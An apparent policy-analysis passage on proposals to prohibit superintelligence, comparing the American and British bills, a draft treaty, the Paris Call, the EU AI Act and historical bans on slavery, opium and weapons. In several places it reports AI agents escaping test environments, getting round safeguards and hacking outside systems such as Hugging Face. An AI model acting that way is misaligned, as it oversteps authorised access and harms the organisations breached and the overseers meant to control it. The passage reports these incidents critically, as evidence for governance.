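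The call lets governments choose the limits, and a ban on superintelligence is not among its examples. Governments could satisfy it and still let companies build superintelligence, as long as the systems could be shut down and did not copy themselves without permission. The call has a much firmer deadline than the other campaigns. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had made declarations about AI but had not agreed on binding red lines.

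Canadian lawmakers campaigned for a treaty on superintelligence in June 2026. Lawmakers can publicise a treaty and press ministers to negotiate it, but only a government can sign it. The campaign has also reached Bloomington, Indiana, where an ordinance has been proposed. A local ban would apply only within the city, so it could do little to prevent a company from building superintelligence elsewhere.

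### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a detailed proposal for such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its first article contains the ban, and most of the later ones cover how governments could check that others were complying.

The fourth article forbids anyone to train a model using more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the American bill's pause begins. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Lower limits apply to post-training, in which developers refine a model after it has learned from a large body of data. An inspector can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but nobody can test a model for superintelligence until it exists.

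Inspectors would also need to know where the computers are, so the fifth article requires governments to move large groups of AI chips into declared sites that they can monitor. The threshold is the computing power of 16 H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small group of chips outside the system would pose little danger by itself.

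The sixth article extends monitoring to chip factories so that new chips do not disappear before they reach a declared site. Under the seventh, inspectors would check what the chips at those sites are doing. A company could still run existing models for customers, but it would have to show that it was not secretly training a larger one.

Limits on computing power lose their value if researchers learn to build better models with fewer operations. The eighth article would therefore restrict research that makes AI more capable, makes its training more efficient, or makes violations harder to detect. The ninth provides for checks such as interviews with researchers. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the system, because a few people can develop a new algorithm without a factory or a large data centre. They would also make some ordinary computer science illegal, so governments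 would have to restrict scientific freedom much more than they did when they banned cluster munitions or blinding lasers.

Article 10 would let governments share intelligence about suspected violations and request inspections at short notice. If a dispute remained unresolved, Article 12 would let members take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from measures such as trade sanctions to, in extreme cases, sabotage and military attacks on AI facilities. Members could take these actions against countries that had never joined.

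The draft combines a suppression convention with arms control. Governments would outlaw private development at home, as they do with drug trafficking, and inspect one another, as they do with nuclear weapons. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, a precedent for using force against a state that tolerates a prohibited trade. But Brazil was far weaker than Britain, and nobody could safely attack data centres in the United States or China, so the plan depends on both countries joining voluntarily.

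### Would the bills outlaw today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the American bill would ban AI that already exists. The bill forbids superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and, according to Roll Call, the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

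Some of the evidence for this objection comes from the sponsors, whose press release said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait, and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers a system that automates research at any speed.

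The definition of superintelligence may have the same problem. In the sponsors' summary, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" extends the ban to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. The summary also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. Because "a broad range" of tasks could be much less than all of them, a prosecutor could plausibly apply this definition to the best models of 2026.

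News reports on the bill as introduced describe a higher threshold. Cappelletti and Roll Call both refer to systems that exceed human cognition, and Stan describes systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. If the final wording matches these reports, a system that only equalled people would not be superintelligence under the bill. But that would not answer Schlangen's main objection, because a less capable system could still have a forbidden precursor trait.

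The sponsors could accept that the bill covers some existing systems. They want to stop development before superintelligence exists, and they see the abilities of current models as a reason to act. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. On this view, the bill is meant to outlaw dangerous models and leave safer ones available. But a single model may help with both medical research and hacking, and companies would have to remove the forbidden traits while keeping most of what makes it useful.

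Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Criminal law already does this with some dangerous objects. A private person who builds a nuclear weapon commits a crime even if nobody detonates it. This comparison fits superintelligence better than the precursor traits, because a system that accelerates AI research also has many harmless uses.

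Drug law offers a possible compromise. The 1988 convention requires governments to monitor precursors, chemicals that can be used to make drugs but often have industrial uses too. It requires criminal penalties for anyone who makes or distributes them knowing they are meant for illegal drug production. Congress could similarly ban superintelligence while licensing research that might lead to it. The American bill already contains a licensing system for advanced AI, so its sponsors could move the precursor traits into that system. They would then have to trust the new department to refuse permission in time.

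ControlAI's definition avoids the comparison with human intelligence. Under the draft, a model that outperformed every mathematician but could not defeat an army or disable a government would not count as superintelligence. Testing for the ability to do either would be difficult because nobody could safely let a system try, so the draft relies on what it calls precursor skills. These include carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction.

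The British draft would criminalise work designed to improve these skills materially, but not possession of a model that has them. The American bill, by contrast, would make it a crime to possess a system with a listed trait. OpenAI's agents showed some skill at hacking when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the British draft, a company could keep such a model but could not deliberately make it better at autonomous hacking. The draft would also forbid automated AI research, but only where the system helps to set the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage.

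Both proposals punish recklessness as well as intent, which Schlangen counts as another fault in the American bill. Without the recklessness rule, a developer could claim that superintelligence was an accidental result of building a better general-purpose assistant, but the rule could also send engineers to prison for misjudging a risk that specialists dispute. To reduce this danger, the British draft would require ministers to publish the precautions developers must take and to create a system for reporting accidents. A developer who followed the precautions would have better evidence of having acted responsibly.

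These differences would become more serious if several countries adopted their own bans. Extradition usually requires that an act be a crime in both the country seeking a suspect and the country holding them. An engineer whose model matched human performance might be a criminal under one country's law but not another's. A convention could resolve the differences by adopting one definition, as negotiators did for blinding lasers, or by limiting the number of training operations. An operations limit is much clearer, but it would ban large models even if they were harmless and might miss a small model that is dangerous.

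### How far the demands have got

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The table distinguishes the main ones by the furthest step they had reached.

| Proposal | Would it ban development of superintelligence? | Would it require criminal penalties? | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call, 2025 | Not necessarily; governments choose the limits | Not necessarily | Demanded |
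| Draft treaty, 2025 | Yes, through national and international controls | Governments would have to prevent private development | Demanded |
| Canadian lawmakers' campaign, 2026 | It seeks a treaty on superintelligence | Depends on the treaty | Demanded |
| American bill, September 2026 | Yes, permanently | Yes, up to 20 years in prison | Introduced |
| British bill, September 2026 | Yes, with a duty to seek a worldwide ban | Yes, up to life in prison in ControlAI's draft | Introduced |
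| Lake's request, November 2026 | It seeks restrictions and binding rules | Not necessarily | Scheduled for Commons debate |

Introducing a bill is a modest achievement. The House of Commons voted on abolishing the slave trade in 1791, but a ban took another 16 years. Sobel's bill has probably not had a second-reading debate. Its supporters have shown that a ban has respectable backing, but not that it could win a majority.

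The content of the demands nevertheless fits stage three well. Sanders, Casar and Sobel want criminal penalties at home and agreements to stop development everywhere else. They have made the international demand unusually early. British abolitionists spent decades trying to change their own country's law before their government raised the issue at the Congress of Vienna. Campaigners against superintelligence have less reason to wait, because a national ban would do little good if a company in another country could build a system that endangered everyone.

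The campaign lacks a government to lead it. The legislators behind these bills cannot negotiate for their countries, and both the American and British governments oppose a ban. A few missionaries who urged Washington to call an opium conference were in a similar position until President Roosevelt agreed to call one. Burnham could help the campaign against superintelligence in the same way by proposing a ban to the G20 in 2027, even if Parliament never passed Sobel's bill.

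## What have governments agreed on together, and is any of it a prohibition?

By early December 2026, no group of governments had agreed to prohibit developing superintelligence. Governments had reached other agreements on frontier AI, several in the weeks after world leaders met at the UN General Assembly in September. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that meeting, compared with three in 2017.

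Nadelmann's fourth stage requires criminal law in much of the world, with conventions and institutions to coordinate it. How close an international text comes to this depends on whether it forbids an act, whether it binds anyone, whether it calls for criminal law, and whether the United States and China have joined. Those two countries matter because their companies build most of the leading models. Bans on the slave trade also had limited effect until they covered the places where the trade continued.

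### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short appeal to companies and governments. The signatories say AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

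They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deploying a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

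This institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories do not say what the thresholds would be or what states would do after meeting. As described, the institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but could not order a company to stop building it. A promise to explore the idea also does not oblige anyone to create the institution.

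News reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish announcement of the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also counts 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call was open to new signatories, but Stanciuc may simply have counted Finland twice.

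The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) says the leaders urged "binding" safety measures. The word fairly describes mandatory testing, but the call itself binds nobody. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the powers that did not sign.

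Støre went a little further than the text. In the Finnish announcement, he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. To act on this, a government would have to slow or stop development if people were losing control. But Støre also praised AI as very useful, saying it can strengthen the economy and improve public services, and the call contains no demand for a pause.

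### The Security Council and the scientific panel

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

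BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that countries would have to cooperate even if they competed and disliked each other. In these remarks, the two men invited governments to share in decisions about AI but did not ask them to outlaw anything.

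Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the bluntest warning, and recent incidents supported it. In its timeline of the intrusion, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. Bengio said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He also rejected the companies' claim that a race with their rivals prevents them from slowing down, arguing that the race results from their own choices.

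Yet Bengio, who had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked the Council for regulation. He proposed licensing frontier AI, which would normally let careful developers continue. His two positions are compatible if the licensing authority would refuse every application to build superintelligence until the statement's conditions were met.

The panel cannot demand a ban, because the General Assembly created it to produce assessments that are relevant to policy without prescribing any. Governments could cite its warning about the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence for either licensing or prohibition.

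A briefing creates no obligations, but the Security Council can create them for every UN member. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt and enforce laws against private persons making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council did in one vote what took opponents of the slave trade and opium decades of treaties. A similar resolution on superintelligence would be the fastest route to stage four, but either the United States or China could veto it, and President Trump rejected global control of AI the day before the briefing.

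### Guterres's proposal

On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a broader framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent and credible oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

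allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see the idea through. He described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", but he proposed a way to manage its risks rather than a ban on building it.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments acted to hold the makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. For frontier models, he instead asked for common baselines, common ways of evaluating and verifying risks, and safeguards to match.

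Many governments at Bridgetown also wanted more access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use it on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of the chips used to run AI, and the summit's closing document urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. They also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These aims are compatible, and most uses of AI in poorer countries have nothing to do with superintelligence. But a campaign to ban superintelligence would have to convince these governments that the ban was not another way of keeping advanced technology from them.

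### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered another group of signatories, which included company heads as well as national leaders. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four research or campaign groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open and the list was changing. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

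The developers' most concrete promise is to install mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

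A company that keeps the shutdown promise will be able to stop a model, but it has not promised to do so in any particular situation. The declaration sets no deadlines and no limit on how capable or dangerous a model may become. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities must establish or recognise those standards, so this commitment requires little in a country that has none. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

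The published versions also differ slightly. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French presidency, include verification among the matters on which governments urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. Any ban on superintelligence would depend on verification, because governments would want to know whether their rivals were complying. The declaration does not specify who would verify what.

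### Earlier agreements

The Paris signatories cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as part of the groundwork for cooperation. American companies and the Chinese company Zhipu AI took part. In one respect the commitments are closer to a prohibition than anything governments signed in 2026, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and breaking the promise would not be illegal.

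The United States and China have signed the same declaration on AI at least once, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They and 26 other countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They agreed to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies, cooperating where appropriate. These commitments required very little of the United States or China.

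The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a treaty on AI that binds the countries that ratify it. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but China has not joined. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, but may decide not to. The treaty largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so a company could usually build superintelligence in its laboratory without putting a government in breach of the treaty.

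### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has gone further than any other group of governments, because its AI Act is law in all 27 member states. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. Since August 2025, companies that offer such models in the EU have had to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data.

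The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it can restrict the model's sale or order the company to obey the rules, reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

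These are serious powers, but they regulate development rather than prohibit it. In Europe, a company may train a model using more than 10^25 operations and sell it if the company meets the additional duties. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the same threshold, but it would stop training above that level during its pause.

The AI Act also contains prohibitions. *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, gives social scoring and manipulative techniques as examples, and the Act now bans "nudification" apps too. Companies that break these prohibitions face fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The EU has not added the development of superintelligence to the prohibited practices.

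Even an order to withdraw a model would apply only to the European market, so a company in California or Hangzhou could keep the model and build a more capable one. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers believe the research exemption covers such tests, according to an October report in The Next Web. If so, the Commission has least power over the work that campaigners most want to stop. Even if the exemption doesn't cover them, the Commission can punish careless testing but the Act may still let careful developers continue.

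### The four questions applied

The table omits the Security Council briefing and the scientific panel's warning, since neither is an agreement that a state can join.

| Text | Does it forbid building superintelligence? | Does it bind? | Does it call for criminal law? | Have the United States and China joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | No | Both |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Only if a company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | No | No | Companies from both countries |
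| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | No | Yes, for states that ratify it | No | United States signed; China did not |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | No | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU | No, it relies on fines and market restrictions | Neither, but the rules cover their companies' sales in Europe |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | No | No | No | Neither |
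| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | No | Neither |
| Guterres's framework, proposed November 2026 | Not as he described it | Undecided | Not as he described it | No text to join yet |

Nothing in the table meets the test for stage four. The binding texts do not forbid developing superintelligence, and no text treats developers as criminals. The Seoul commitments come closest to a prohibition, but they are voluntary promises by companies.

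### Are these steps towards a ban?

Early agreements against the slave trade were also weak. The powers that condemned it at Vienna in 1815 set no date for ending it, and governments did not sign a general convention until 1890. The Vienna declaration was important even though it required little. The texts of 2026 could similarly lead to stricter agreements.

Governments could arrive at a ban by applying a principle they have already accepted. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call say that AI must remain under human control, and they make no exception for AI that is useful or well designed. If people cannot control a system far more intelligent than themselves, that principle rules out building one. Altman and Greg Brockman have conceded that good alignment might not solve the problem of control.

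The proposed institution could also support a prohibition. It would give governments a reason to meet when AI reached an agreed level and a way to check what companies had built, both of which a ban would need. The Paris Call already extends to training and internal use, whereas much of the earlier law concerned products on the market.

But the signatories of the Vienna declaration condemned the slave trade on moral grounds and left the means of ending it for later. The 2026 signatories have started with measures such as tests, incident reports and evaluators, and have not condemned the attempt to build superintelligence. Britain had also banned its own slave trade eight years before it went to Vienna, while no government that signed the 2026 texts has banned the development of superintelligence at home.

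### Or a system of licensed development?

The Paris Call opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence". Its signatories want the technology to be safe, but also useful and widely available. They want a predictable regulatory framework and mention companies' need for legal certainty. Governments use this kind of language about an industry they expect to continue.

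The choice of signatories also suggests regulation rather than prohibition. OpenAI and Anthropic signed as partners with duties, a role the Vienna declaration of 1815 did not give slave traders. Companies might promise to end their main business if they feared the consequences enough, but they have an obvious interest in rules that let them continue. A company that holds a licence can also cite the government's approval when critics call its work reckless.

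Guterres's examples fit licensing too. Governments certify aircraft, approve medicines and license nuclear power stations, and the public has largely accepted all three. Such arrangements can last. After the United States repealed its national ban on alcohol in 1933, most states turned to licences and taxes, and prohibition never came close to returning.

However, medicine and nuclear energy both combine licensing with a prohibition. Governments license the medical use of opiates and imprison people who sell them outside that system. Most countries have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while keeping the right to nuclear power under inspection. A similar arrangement for AI would license ordinary frontier models and forbid superintelligence. An agreement that licenses AI could therefore still contain a prohibition if it identified a kind of system that nobody may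 build, but no international text has yet done so.

Opium is the best historical evidence that regulation can turn into prohibition. Governments built the 1961 prohibition on earlier conventions that had controlled a legal trade, and the reporting system helped reveal leaks in the legal supply, which strengthened the case for tighter rules. But prohibition came 49 years after the first convention, and regulation let the trade continue in the meantime, with colonial governments selling opium to smokers for much of that period. If superintelligence is as close as Hinton and Christiano believe, a ban that took even five years might come too late.

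Judging by their wording, the 2026 texts look more like the foundations of a licensing system than early steps towards a ban. They could later be used to support a prohibition, but their signatories have not said they want one.

A ban can also follow when attempts at regulation fail. Norway began the negotiations that banned cluster munitions after talks on restricting them broke down in 2006, so its government knows how to start a prohibition treaty without the major powers. It has not tried to start one for superintelligence. On 12 November 2026, seven weeks after the call for control, Norway and Britain agreed in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) to work more closely on AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

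## What evidence would show movement to the next stage?

A treaty in force, a long list of member countries or a majority at a conference would not be enough to show that governments are turning against superintelligence. Campaigners for other bans have won each of these and then made little further progress towards a global prohibition.

### Campaigns that came close and stopped

The United Nations' *Convention for the Suppression of the Traffic in Persons* (1949) replaced several older agreements on what governments had called the white slave traffic. Its text had the main features of Nadelmann's fourth stage. Its parties promised to punish anyone who procured another person for prostitution, even if that person consented and nobody crossed a border. It took effect in July 1951, less than two years after the General Assembly adopted it. Yet DoCarmo (2019), in *Meaning-making at the United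 Nations*, says it had "little to no effect".

The treaty's entry into force was a misleading sign because it required only two ratifications, so the treaty could take effect while almost every government ignored it. Britain and the United States never joined. Many countries continued to tolerate or license brothels, and the Netherlands and Germany strengthened the legal status of the business in the early 2000s.

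A UN protocol on human trafficking, adopted in 2000, had much wider support. By March 2019, 173 countries had ratified it and 168 had made trafficking a crime. The protocol lets governments permit prostitution and targets coercion, deception and exploitation, which few governments would defend. DoCarmo argues that trafficking's return to the international agenda was not a direct response to the problem getting worse. A more serious AI incident might likewise attract attention without bringing a treaty closer. Even widespread criminal law may not suppress an activity, since *The Global Prohibition Regime Against Trafficking in Persons* calls the results of the trafficking regime limited.

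Opponents of nuclear weapons have a stronger treaty, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons, and requires them to impose criminal penalties for violations under their jurisdiction. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these are a majority of the world's countries.

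None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Nor have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The nine states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, according to *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which pressed for the treaty.

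In this case the number of parties was misleading, because the countries that joined had no nuclear weapons to give up. Growth has also slowed. The United Nations' *Dangerous nuclear rhetoric and threats trigger stark wake up call* counted 73 parties in March 2025, so only two more joined in the following twenty months. The review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urged all other states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties adopted it by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026), but they did not include the governments that depend on deterrence.

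Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have tried to keep the military powers involved. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the CCW, the 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, where every decision needs consensus. Before the convention's November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Midway through the conference week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed about half the UN's membership as supporters.

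Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how little survived of this proposal for governments to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main provisions to show that they had not agreed on the wording. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, they were considering a weaker text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The final text left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

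A majority existed, but under consensus a single country could block it. The Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, although Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal that year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while conceding that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically.

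Supporters of the nuclear ban avoided a veto by negotiating without the nuclear powers, but their treaty does not bind those powers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons kept the major powers in the Geneva talks and got no treaty. Campaigners against superintelligence will face the same choice as long as the US government opposes a ban.

### How many countries are enough?

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, offer a rough guide to how much support a campaign needs. They divide the spread of norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, into three phases. At first, campaigners must persuade governments one by one, usually with the help of a movement inside the country. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly even without pressure at home, because their leaders want to belong and be well thought of. They call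 this second phase a norm cascade. In the final phase, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. The American campaign began in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries, about a third of the total at the time, had given women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years.

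The equivalent mark today is about 64 countries, a third of the UN's 193 members. Reaching it does not guarantee a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that scholars had not explained why these tipping points occur or how to predict them. The nuclear ban has passed the mark, with 75 parties, but has gained few since.

The AI declarations of 2026 have far fewer signatories. Twenty countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control, and nine had signed the Paris Call by the Dutch government's count. Canada signed both, so the two lists cover at most 28 countries, less than half of 64.

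Even 64 signatures on those texts would not count as support for a ban, because neither text forbids building superintelligence. By early December 2026, no government had adopted the norm that campaigners want.

### Which countries count most?

Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that some states matter more than others, and they call a state critical if the campaign cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the campaign against them. France and Britain produced landmines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped set off the cascade later that year. A state can also be influential because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

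The landmine treaty is the best evidence that a ban can spread without a great power. About 60 countries supported it by May 1997. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, reports that 122 signed it that December, although the United States refused. Finnemore and Sikkink give a figure of 124 and mistakenly call these signatures ratifications. Signing is only the first step, and just over 60 countries had ratified the treaty by the time Rutherford wrote.

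Canada and its allies had taken the landmine negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a ban could not even get onto the agenda. The new talks allowed majority voting. Nobody called a vote, but the possibility discouraged delegations from trying to weaken the ban. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay, a different definition of a mine, stricter verification and a right to withdraw in an emergency. The other governments refused because they wanted a ban without exceptions.

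They also left out nearly all verification, partly to attract more members. Rutherford thinks this was tolerable because most signatories did not need landmines to defend themselves and a hidden stock of them would not threaten another country's survival. Secret nuclear or biological weapons could pose such a threat. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, a secret project to build it would be at least as serious, so a quick treaty without inspections would reassure few governments.

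The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only after 44 listed countries have ratified it. More than 170 countries have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 have not. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century, though President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny. Behaviour can change before the law does, so it needs to be assessed separately.

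The critical states for superintelligence are the United States and China. A few other countries matter because of what they supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips but is not a UN member, so a count of UN members would leave it out.

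Finnemore and Sikkink found some support for the idea that norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has a clear cause. This could explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign with many of the same organisers did not. The harm predicted from superintelligence lacks such a clear cause, so campaigners may need to win over more than a third of states before the rest begin to follow.

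### Tests for each passage

Nadelmann set no thresholds, so the ones below are judgements based on the historical marks and the campaigns that stalled. Readers who prefer a threshold of 50 or 100 countries can change that number and keep the rest of the test.

| Passage | Event | Who must act | Threshold | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing stage two | A government stops funding and promoting attempts to build superintelligence, and gives their danger or wrongness as the reason | The United States and China | One gives up the work for at least a year, and the other no longer sponsors it openly | US Federal Register and federal budget; Chinese State Council documents; speeches at the UN |
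| Reaching a full stage three | A government asks all others to join a treaty that bans development and requires criminal penalties | Any national government, as sponsor | A conference opens with a mandate to negotiate the ban | The sponsor's foreign ministry; General Assembly resolutions and votes |
| Entering stage four | Criminal laws against development take effect and the authorities apply them | The countries where companies train the leading models, and many others | The United States, China and about 64 countries in all, with a treaty or institution to coordinate them | National statute books; court and inspection records; the UN Treaty Collection |
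| Moving backwards | A government repeals its ban, leaves a treaty, or licenses a superintelligence project | Any government that had turned against the activity | One critical state, or several others within a few years | The same sources, including notices of withdrawal |

Like Nadelmann's definition, the threshold for stage two allows for some concealment, so changes in how officials talk are useful evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms prompt people to justify themselves. The American government felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them. Officials who called superintelligence a regrettable necessity would show similar recognition of a norm against it, while officials who promised to win the race would not.

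Budgets and contracts are better evidence than use of the phrase "super intelligence", which American agencies now apply to all AI. A government's treatment of its own laboratories is also better evidence, because a state that forbids companies to build superintelligence while building it in secret has only taken over the work. The one-year requirement is meant to exclude gestures, but it may be too short, since the United States reversed its position on privateering after twelve years.

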